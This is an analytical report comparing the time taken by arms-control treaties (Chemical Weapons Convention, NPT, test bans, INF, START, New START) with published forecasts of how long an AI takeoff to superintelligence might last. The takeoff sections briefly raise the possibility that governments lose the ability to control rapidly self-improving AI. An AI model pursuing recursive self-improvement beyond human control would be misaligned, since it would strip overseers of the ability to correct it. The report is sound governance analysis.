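# How long international agreements take, compared with how long an AI takeoff might last

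## What has to happen before an international agreement takes effect?

An international agreement is a commitment between two or more governments, usually in writing. Governments have used such agreements to ban chemical weapons, restrict nuclear tests and cut pollution, and some researchers and officials now propose them for advanced AI. Most take years to make, which may be too long if there is an AI takeoff, the researchers' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond human ability. Models of takeoff define its start and end differently, and in several of them it lasts between a few months and a few years. An agreement is useless if it takes effect after the danger can no longer be controlled, so the time needed to make one matters as well as its content.

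A treaty with inspections normally goes through ten steps: a proposal, a mandate to negotiate, formal talks, an adopted text, signature, ratification, entry into force, domestic laws, the creation of an inspecting body, and working verification, when the parties can check each other's compliance. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation, a space security organization, gives the most detailed recent account of the early steps. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. The selection criteria included wide ratification and good compliance, so the study tells us more about how treaties succeed than about how often proposals fail.

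### From proposal to adopted text

A proposal usually comes from one government or a small group of them. Bennett found that a very powerful state was behind every successful treaty on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The political situation is the main cause of delay at this stage, and a proposal can be delayed for decades until conditions improve. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, and interviewees told Bennett that the two governments dropped the idea because of the invasion.

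Governments then need a mandate, which is a forum's decision that negotiations may begin and on what subject. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, decides by consensus, so in practice every member has a veto. Bennett describes a deadlock there of about 30 years, in which members have struggled to agree even on a programme of work. Formal talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons never started. Governments can instead use the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but this can also be slow. The Assembly's 2006 resolution on an arms trade treaty only opened a period of exploration, and the negotiations themselves began in 2012.

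In the formal talks, diplomats bargain under instructions from their governments. Most of the progress happens in small groups that the chairperson puts together, and these groups move at the pace of the slowest state. Within each state, ministries, the armed forces and the intelligence services also bargain with one another, sometimes as extensively as the diplomats do. Staff turnover also slows the talks. Some of Bennett's interviewees recalled new delegates who did not know why their own country had objected to a provision.

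The same interviewees said verification was perhaps the hardest element to negotiate. During talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction, the United States declared itself open to on-site inspection. It did not want inspections, but it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad. When the Soviet Union accepted, the US delegation had to reverse its position, and work on those provisions slowed.

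The negotiators finish by adopting a text. According to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, the participating states can adopt it by consensus, or an international conference can adopt it by a vote, which by default requires two-thirds of the states present and voting. A consensus rule can block a treaty even at this point. When India and Pakistan refused to support the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, its supporters had to take it to the General Assembly. Adoption settles the wording but does not commit any state to the treaty's limits.

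### From signature to entry into force

Signing a treaty that also requires ratification commits a government to fairly little. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature in such cases does not establish consent to be bound. It expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process and creates a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a government has signed but not ratified a treaty capping some activity, other signatories cannot yet hold it to the limit or send inspectors. A government can also put off signing for as long as it likes.

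Ratification is how a state consents to be bound, and each state ratifies under its own constitution. In the United States, the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. For example, the United States has not ratified the test-ban treaty, even though it helps pay for the treaty's monitoring system. Ratification may also be delayed without outright opposition, because an election is coming or the treaty has slipped down the agenda. Kisselev, then a counsellor at the Russian embassy in The Hague, wrote in *Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that after 1993 other arms control talks and the expansion of NATO had largely taken over national agendas.

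A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have accepted it. Its text sets the condition for this, normally a number of ratifications. Among the examples in the United Nations handbook, a 1956 convention on slavery needed only two states, and the 1979 constitution of the UN Industrial Development Organization needed at least eighty. Some treaties also specify which states must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required 55 parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear research or power reactors. Any one of them can hold it up indefinitely, and it was still not in force when Bennett's study appeared in January 2025, some 28 years after the treaty was adopted.

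Without strict thresholds for entry into force, a treaty might bind only the states whose behaviour matters least and leave those that comply at a disadvantage. However, according to the UN handbook, such conditions normally delay entry into force.

Most treaties then have a waiting period of 30 days to 12 months after the last required ratification, which gives governments time to pass or activate domestic laws. The test-ban treaty's waiting period is 180 days, and the treaty also could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature, even if all 44 states had ratified it in the first week. Governments can get around this part of the process, for example by applying a treaty provisionally or making a political commitment that is not legally binding.

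### From entry into force to working verification

A treaty can be legally in force for months while nobody can check whether the parties obey it. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what work remains after a treaty takes effect.

Legislatures have to turn the treaty into domestic law, because a treaty addressed to governments does not by itself regulate a chemical company. Many countries are slow to do this. At the end of 1997, eight months after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, fewer than a third of its 105 parties had reported their implementing laws. The *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998), from the convention's inspecting body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gives the number as 31 in one place and 26 in another. Some of the other parties may have had laws and failed to report them.

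The parties also have to create the inspecting body, with a budget, staff, equipment and rules. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention founded theirs, the OPCW, at a conference in The Hague from 6 to 23 May 1997. According to the Acronym Institute, a dispute over the director-general's contract lasted until the early morning of the final day. The first budget took longer to draft because of that dispute, an argument over the list of approved inspection equipment, and the US position on who should pay for verifying the destruction of American weapons.

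Inspectors then had to wait for each state to declare its weapons and chemical plants before they knew where to go. Declarations were due within 30 days, but only 31 of the 87 states that owed one (36%) met the deadline. The United States sent an extensive report on 29 May, within the limit, according to the Arms Control Association, but the OPCW's report shows that the United States later acknowledged it had not met all the requirements.

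The first inspection began on 1 June 1997. According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997), it took place at a US facility that was already destroying chemical weapons when the convention entered into force. This was about as easy a case as inspectors could hope for. Russia did not become a party until December. By the end of the year inspectors had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries, but they had brought no analytical equipment of their own and relied on their hosts' instruments for any samples. In 37 inspections the host state restricted the use of approved equipment. The Arms Control Association reported that by mid-February 1998 the OPCW had made initial visits to all the original parties' declared weapons-related sites. Inspections of ordinary industrial plants had only just begun.

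### How long did the Chemical Weapons Convention take?

There are several reasonable ways to measure how long an agreement takes, depending on which steps start and end the count. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention was adopted on 3 September 1992 after 12 years of negotiations, opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban* dates the start of the talks to 1980, which fits the UN's count. The durations below are calculated from these dates and the inspection dates already given.

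| From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks (1980) | Adopted text (3 September 1992) | About 12 years |
| Start of talks (1980) | First inspection (1 June 1997) | About 17 years |
| Adopted text | Entry into force (29 April 1997) | 4 years 8 months |
| Opening for signature (13 January 1993) | Entry into force | 4 years 3 months |
| Adopted text | First inspection | 4 years 9 months |
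| Entry into force | First inspection | 33 days |
| Entry into force | First visits to the original parties' declared weapons-related sites complete (mid-February 1998) | About 9½ months |

One could also start counting much earlier. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the convention, dates serious efforts at chemical disarmament back more than a century and the first international agreement on chemical weapons to 1675. Bennett reports that individual states worked on verification for 30 years before the treaty.

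The most useful figure depends on what already exists when governments decide to act. If they have no agreed text, the precedent is 17 years. If they have a finished text, the better comparison is the 4 years and 9 months from adoption to first inspection. The 33-day figure is the easiest to misuse, because it covers the end of a long preparation and is little help in estimating how fast anyone could build an inspectorate from nothing.

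*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), called the convention the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated, so a narrower agreement might go faster. But one of Bennett's interviewees thought the convention's conclusion was "extraordinarily lucky in terms of timing", so 17 years is not obviously a pessimistic figure for a treaty of that scope.

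### Which steps can overlap?

Some steps must happen in order. States cannot ratify a text that negotiators are still changing, and the agreement cannot take effect until it has the required ratifications. Inspectors gained their right of access only when the convention took effect, and routine visits depended on the declarations.

Much of the remaining work can happen in parallel. Dozens of legislatures can consider the same treaty at once, so the slowest state whose ratification the treaty needs determines the total delay. Governments can test inspection methods while talks continue. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament for June 1992 include a Spanish report on a trial "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit that one party may demand of another. Governments can also start setting up an inspecting body before it legally exists. The convention's signatories set up a Preparatory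 Commission to write detailed procedures, and an OPCW index of its papers shows that experts were working on staff rules in late 1994, two and a half years before the organisation was founded. Several signatories also drafted their domestic laws during this period. The first inspection came a month after entry into force, which would hardly have been possible without this preparation.

Preparation has limits, though, because governments have less reason to settle awkward questions before a treaty binds them. Kisselev complained that the Preparatory Commission had failed to solve many of the problems left to it. At the end of 1997, the parties still disagreed about the costs of verification and how to judge whether old chemical weapons were usable.

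If governments did all the work that can be done early, the remaining steps would be agreement on the text, ratification by the states that matter, the waiting period, declarations and first visits. Drafters can set a short waiting period and declaration deadline in the text, and existing treaties have used 30 days for each. Ratification is much harder to shorten. Ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention took about four years, which Bennett says was two years longer than most people had expected, even though the text was finished and the US president strongly supported it.

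## How long do models say an AI takeoff would last?

Published estimates of how long an AI takeoff would last range from days to decades. Many are shorter than the four years governments spent ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. The estimates are hard to compare because they use different start and end points, and forecasters have no past takeoff to check their methods against.

### What would governments have time to do?

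Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, divided takeoffs into three categories in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated a takeoff as ending with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and considered what people could do before it arrived.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to try one policy, see how it worked and try another, and to train experts and build new institutions. Even a process as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which took 17 years from the first talks to the first inspection, might fit within that time.

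A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Bostrom thought people would have almost no chance to deliberate and might not notice anything unusual until it was too late. The outcome would depend on preparations they had already made. If the takeoff lasted days, someone might still carry out a simple action planned in advance.

A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. Bostrom expected this to give people some chance to respond, but too little time to create new political systems or surveillance regimes, or to solve complicated coordination problems. They could still use the systems they already had.

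The moderate category includes both two-month and six-year takeoffs. Six years is longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention took to get from an adopted text to its first inspection. Many later writers also call a one-year takeoff fast, although it falls within the moderate category. Readers can therefore tell little about whether an agreement is feasible from a label unless it comes with a specific length of time.

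### How long from automated coding to superintelligence?

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives a widely discussed estimate of the time between a "superhuman coder" and artificial superintelligence. A superhuman coder does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. The two milestones in between are a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher, and a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better.

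For each gap, they first asked how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help and without more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work, and ran a simulation in which the speed-up grows from one milestone to the next.

| Gap | Median time with human researchers only | 80% interval | Speed-up from AI, start to end |
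|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no gap at all) | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 to 25 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 times |

To estimate the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. The simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or three to four months. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated 0.55 years for the same gap.

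The median forecast for the whole takeoff is about one year. If a superhuman coder appears in March 2027, the forecast puts superintelligence in April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. That would compress more than a century of human research into 13 months, and most of the compression depends on speed-ups of at least 25 times, which nobody has observed. The interval for the last gap before superintelligence reaches a million years, which suggests that the forecasters knew very little about it. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

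That month they and two colleagues also published a replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from an "automated coder", an AI that can take over all of a company's coding. It allows for growth in compute, which the earlier forecast held fixed, and puts more weight on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

The length of the takeoff depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer when taste is the only thing improving, although extra compute and better coding also contribute to progress. Some simulated takeoffs finish within months of AI fully automating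 AI research, while others stall until companies add more compute.

With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A takeoff of three years or more is therefore more likely than not according to the model, but not according to Lifland. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

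The AI Futures Project published another update on 16 August 2026. The model now includes the time needed to retrain AI systems so that they benefit from software improvements, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. The forecasters also clarified that their predictions assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Any government action that slowed development would therefore lengthen the takeoff and leave more time to negotiate.

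### How much progress could fit into a year?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden instead asked how much AI could improve within a fixed period. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without more chips. Their model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The results depend mostly on three parameters.

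The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI has taken over the research. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They assumed software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months, so the median implies a doubling about every 11 days. Part of the evidence was a survey of only five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

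The returns to software research, written *r*, determine whether progress then accelerates or slows down. The model calculates each doubling time from the previous one:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* reflects how much effort is wasted when more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling is shorter than the last if *r* is above 1 and longer if *r* is below 1. The estimates for *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

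The last parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches a fundamental limit. They estimated 6 to 16 factors of ten, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, and said this estimate involved a fair amount of guesswork. As software approaches the limit, *r* falls and progress slows.

| AI progress, measured at recent rates | Chance it fits within one year | Chance it fits within four months |
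|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These figures measure how much AI progress could be compressed into a short period, not how long a takeoff would last. Even if AI made three years' progress within four months, which is given a 40% chance, progress could continue long afterwards, or governments could lose the ability to control AI well before the four months ended. Forethought notes that three years separated the language model GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think a similar jump from systems that already match top human experts in AI research would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields.

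They hold compute constant, which understates progress if companies keep adding chips. But they also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risk, and a company that did any of this would move more slowly. Their rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion faster than the *AI 2027* median.

### Could the acceleration run out?

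A short takeoff normally requires a strong feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Fully automating the research does not guarantee a strong loop, because progress might jump when AI takes over and then slow down as improvements become harder to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be. They do not estimate how long a takeoff would last. The nine economists looked for the conditions for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps progress speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing. In their simplified calculation this happens when

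return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appeared to be tripling each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and found a value of 6.5 for the response of capability to better algorithms. The remaining term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

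Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value may be further below the threshold. However, they also think the value is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

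The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving. One estimate the economists list is a tenfold gain each year instead of a tripling. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than the economists assumed, because AI companies have been giving AI coding systems much more compute, and this would raise the threshold again.

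Bottlenecks seem to me a better argument for a slower takeoff.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if many more AI researchers shared the same chips, they might spend much of their time waiting. Some algorithmic improvements may only help in larger training runs. Others are limited in size, since a program that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI might therefore cause a burst of progress in the parts of research it is good at, until the remaining parts become the bottleneck.

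AI could also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code more efficient, and much more slowly at everything else. AI research would then take off before AI had much effect on most other fields, and governments might have longer to respond than the pace of the research implied. Politics could also slow a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

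In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, two of the nine economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They called their calibration "very loose".

All these models rely on guessed parameters, as the modellers largely acknowledge. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values have an empirical basis, and Davidson and Houlden put little faith in their specific numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of takeoff length rose between April and December 2025, mainly because they adopted a new way of modelling the feedback loop. This uncertainty affects long forecasts as much as short ones, so it is a reason to plan for a range of durations rather than to expect a slow takeoff.

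### Which durations are useful for testing an agreement?

The five durations below cover most of the range in which the speed of negotiation would matter. Only the 12-month figure is a published median for the length of a takeoff. The 18- and 36-month figures follow two scenarios by Gan. Durations marked "illustrative" are for comparison and are not forecasts.

| Duration | Source or status | Related estimate |
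|---|---|---|
| One week | Illustrative; close to the upper end of Bostrom's fast category | None in these models |
| 4 months | Illustrative; taken from the shorter period used by Forethought | About 40% chance of more than 3 years' progress in this time, which is not a takeoff length |
| 12 months | Median from Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder to superintelligence | 26% chance of a takeoff under one year in the AI Futures Model, 30% in Lifland's own view |
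| 18 months | Illustrative; Gan's shorter scenario | None in these models |
| 36 months | Illustrative; Gan's longer scenario | 43% chance of a takeoff under three years in the AI Futures Model, 60% in Lifland's own view |

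## How long did arms-control and nonproliferation treaties take?

Of the eight treaties compared here, only four led to inspections. The quickest was New START, a 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which took about two years from the first proposal to the first inspection. The other three took between eight and fourteen years. New START would have fit into a 36-month takeoff, but no treaty led to inspections within 18 months of the first proposal.

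The time in brackets is the interval since the previous column, to the nearest month.

| Treaty and subject | First serious proposal | Start of formal talks | Signature | Entry into force | First verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space) | April 1954 | October 1958 (4 years 7 months) | August 1963 (4 years 9 months) | October 1963 (2 months) | No inspections; states use their own instruments |
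| Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (spread of nuclear weapons) | October 1958 | March 1962 (3 years 5 months) | July 1968 (6 years 4 months) | March 1970 (1 year 8 months) | February 1972 (1 year 11 months) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | July 1969 (11 months) | April 1972 (2 years 9 months) | March 1975 (3 years) | None |
| SALT I (US and Soviet missiles and missile defences) | January 1967 | November 1969 (2 years 10 months) | May 1972 (2 years 6 months) | October 1972 (4 months) | No inspections; satellites from the start |
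| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | December 1979 | November 1981 (2 years) | December 1987 (6 years) | June 1988 (6 months) | July 1988 (1 month) |
| START I (US and Soviet long-range weapons) | May 1982 | June 1982 (2 months) | July 1991 (9 years 1 month) | December 1994 (3 years 4 months) | March 1995 (3 months) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (all nuclear tests) | April 1954 | January 1994 (39 years 10 months) | September 1996 (2 years 8 months) | Not in force | No inspections; monitoring stations partly in operation |
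| New START (US and Russian long-range weapons) | April 2009 | May 2009 (2 months) | April 2010 (11 months) | February 2011 (10 months) | April 2011 (2 months) |

The first column involves the most judgement. For both test bans, it uses India's 1954 proposal, which NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)* lists as the first. The Soviet Union proposed a ban in May 1955, but Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, regard the superpowers' proposals of that period as mainly propaganda. For the NPT, the last column gives the date when the first inspection agreement under the treaty took effect.

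Seven of the eight treaties entered into force. Their median time was 4 years 9 months from the start of talks to signature, and 10 months from signature to entry into force. Negotiation usually took longer than ratification, but not for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of a fast arms-control agreement. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, American and British envoys met Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and the negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August, the U.S. Senate approved it on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 12 days of talks, apparently starting from the envoys' arrival on 14 July.

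The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took 87 days from the first meeting to entry into force, which would fit into a four-month takeoff. But the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a complete test ban since October 1958 and had spent most of that time arguing about inspections.

The difficulty was that an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe a summer 1958 conference where scientists from both sides studied the problem. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide to inspect a suspicious site.

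The United States wanted on-site inspections, partly because President Eisenhower hoped they would open up Soviet society. Soviet leaders feared spying and at first insisted on what amounted to a veto. New American data then suggested that the scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. The data turned out to be wrong but complicated the talks for years. In spring 1960 the negotiators nevertheless agreed on a ban that would have exempted small underground tests. They left their leaders to decide the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the exempted tests. Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared.

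By early 1963 much of the argument was about how many inspections to allow each year. American officials had long used a figure of 20, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reports that the United States had come down to seven, and according to Burr and Montford, President Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Daley argues that both sides' figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and did not come from seismology. If so, better instruments alone would not have settled the matter. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work.

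Khrushchev ended the argument over inspections by withdrawing his offer to allow them. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, the chief American negotiator, Harriman, reported that Khrushchev refused even a single inspection at the first meeting. He would still allow unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", as part of a complete test ban. He also offered a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which would need no inspectors. Harriman saw no point in a long argument and agreed to discuss the limited ban.

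Both sides brought drafts to the talks. The Western draft dated from August 1962, and the United States had first raised a ban of this kind in 1959. Khrushchev gave way on naming France in the treaty, since France was not at the talks. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records a fear, a few days into the talks, that this demand would delay the test ban. The negotiators left the pact out of the treaty.

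The 1963 Test Ban Treaty was quick to conclude because it left out underground tests. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has five short articles and no provision for verification. Each state relied on its own instruments to detect explosions in the air, the sea and space. The treaty also needed ratification by only three governments. It achieved its main aim of reducing radioactive fallout, although France and China did not join and continued testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

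The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese explain that Kennedy won the support of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Public pressure for a complete ban also weakened once the most visible explosions had stopped, and underground testing went on for another three decades.

An AI agreement made the same way would cover only what governments could already observe from outside. It might still be worth having, but it would offer little protection if it didn't cover the dangerous work.

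In 1958, the three governments had stopped testing even faster, without a treaty. Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension on 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their report, and the moratorium was due to begin ten weeks later. It lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. Kimball and Boese count 178 nuclear tests in 1962, a record at the time.

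### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It also requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called "safeguards", began years after states signed the treaty.

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, brought the idea behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 1958 (Aiken, 1958). Formal talks began in March 1962 at an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva, but governments initially treated the subject as part of much wider disarmament plans or as a side measure, according to Shaker (2016). The United States presented a draft treaty there in August 1965. An official history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) places the breakthrough between September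 1966 and August 1967. The Acronym Institute says the final text came largely from bilateral talks between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Safeguards were one of the hardest remaining questions. West Germany, Italy and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, already had a shared inspection system and did not want to lose it. In August 1967, American negotiators insisted that the treaty let Euratom's safeguards continue and allow a transition period, according to a document that the U.S. State Department (2018) declassified. That month the two superpowers presented a draft that left the safeguards article blank.

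The safeguards article that negotiators eventually wrote for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to reach agreements with the IAEA but leaves out most of the details. Governments could therefore open the treaty for signature in July 1968 before deciding what inspectors would be allowed to do. The IAEA set up a committee to work out a standard agreement only after the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

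The IAEA was already more than ten years old, so nobody had to create an inspectorate. However, its earlier agreements had covered only particular plants and materials, while the NPT required checks on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Nearly 50 states joined the committee, which met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, according to the IAEA's *ready for negotiation* (1971). Its members had to decide who would pay, how to protect commercial secrets and how much routine inspection each type of plant should face. They also decided that a state could turn down a particular inspector. The technical part of their recommendations ran to 90 clauses.

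The IAEA's governing board saved some time by letting officials start negotiating with individual countries from unfinished drafts (IAEA, 1971). The board approved the first two agreements, with Finland and Austria, on 9 June 1971. Finland's took effect on 9 February 1972, 23 months after the treaty did and more than three and a half years after the treaty was signed. Most of the countries that had ratified early were supposed to conclude their agreements by the end of that month.

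Finland was also one of the easier countries. The Euratom members without nuclear weapons concluded a joint agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, but it did not take effect until 1977. Even then, the inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and places. The IAEA's *50 years of NPT Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the agency can fully verify peaceful use only in countries that have accepted this additional agreement.

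### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty abolished US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The talks began in November 1981 and took six years, including nearly 16 months when the two sides did not meet.

Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, links the breakdown of the talks to the war scare of autumn 1983, when Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack. The Soviet delegation left that November as the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany. It returned in March 1985, after the worst of the crisis had passed.

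The breakdown in talks took up less than a quarter of the six years. For most of the rest, the two governments disagreed about which missiles to include and, after 1985, about a Soviet demand that the United States also limit its missile defence programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped that demand in February 1987. He and President Reagan signed the treaty just over nine months later.

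Ratification took less than six months, and the first inspections began on 1 July 1988, one month after entry into force. The United States had set up an inspection agency that January, while the treaty was still before the Senate. Negotiators had already listed the missile sites and described how inspections would work in the treaty and its protocols, so there was no equivalent of the IAEA committee's 82 meetings. The six years of talks therefore include part of the time needed to arrange inspections.

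They also made inspection easier by abolishing a whole class of missile. After the elimination period even one would be a violation, so inspectors did not need to work out whether a country had too many. The United States dropped its demand for inspections at any suspicious site, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft.

### Why was New START so much faster than START I?

START I, the first treaty to cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, took nine years to negotiate and then more than another three years to enter into force. The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing it, which left the weapons in four countries. The treaty could not take effect until all four had ratified it, and Russia also waited for Ukraine to join the NPT.

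New START went from proposal to signature in a year. The United States and Russia could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START I, and both had officials with 15 years' experience of applying them. START I was also due to expire in December 2009, which gave the negotiators a deadline. They settled for lighter verification, with at most 18 inspections a year and no permanent American monitors at a Russian missile factory. They still missed the deadline by four months, and about 16 months passed without inspections before those under the new treaty began.

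New START took two years, but START I, which had to settle many of the same questions for the first time, took nearly 13 years from proposal to inspection. New START's timeline is therefore a poor estimate for a first agreement on a new technology.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

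The United States and Russia are also out of practice at negotiating. Sokov estimates that the United States and the Soviet Union were in negotiations for all but about five of the years from 1969 to 1991, while the United States and Russia negotiated for only about five of the years from 1992 to 2025. Cold War delegations often met daily for weeks or months. The regular US-Russian talks after 2010 were usually held twice a year for a day or two, which Sokov says was enough time to exchange formal statements but little else.

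### Which treaties never took effect or never gained inspections?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature 30 years ago and still lacks some of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The formal talks took less than three years, but Daley notes that negotiators could build on two decades of work by an international group of scientists, who had developed and tested ideas that went into the verification system. The monitoring network already partly operates without the treaty in force, and some of the experts Bennett interviewed thought it was a large part of the reason for the norm against testing. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site under the treaty until it enters into force.

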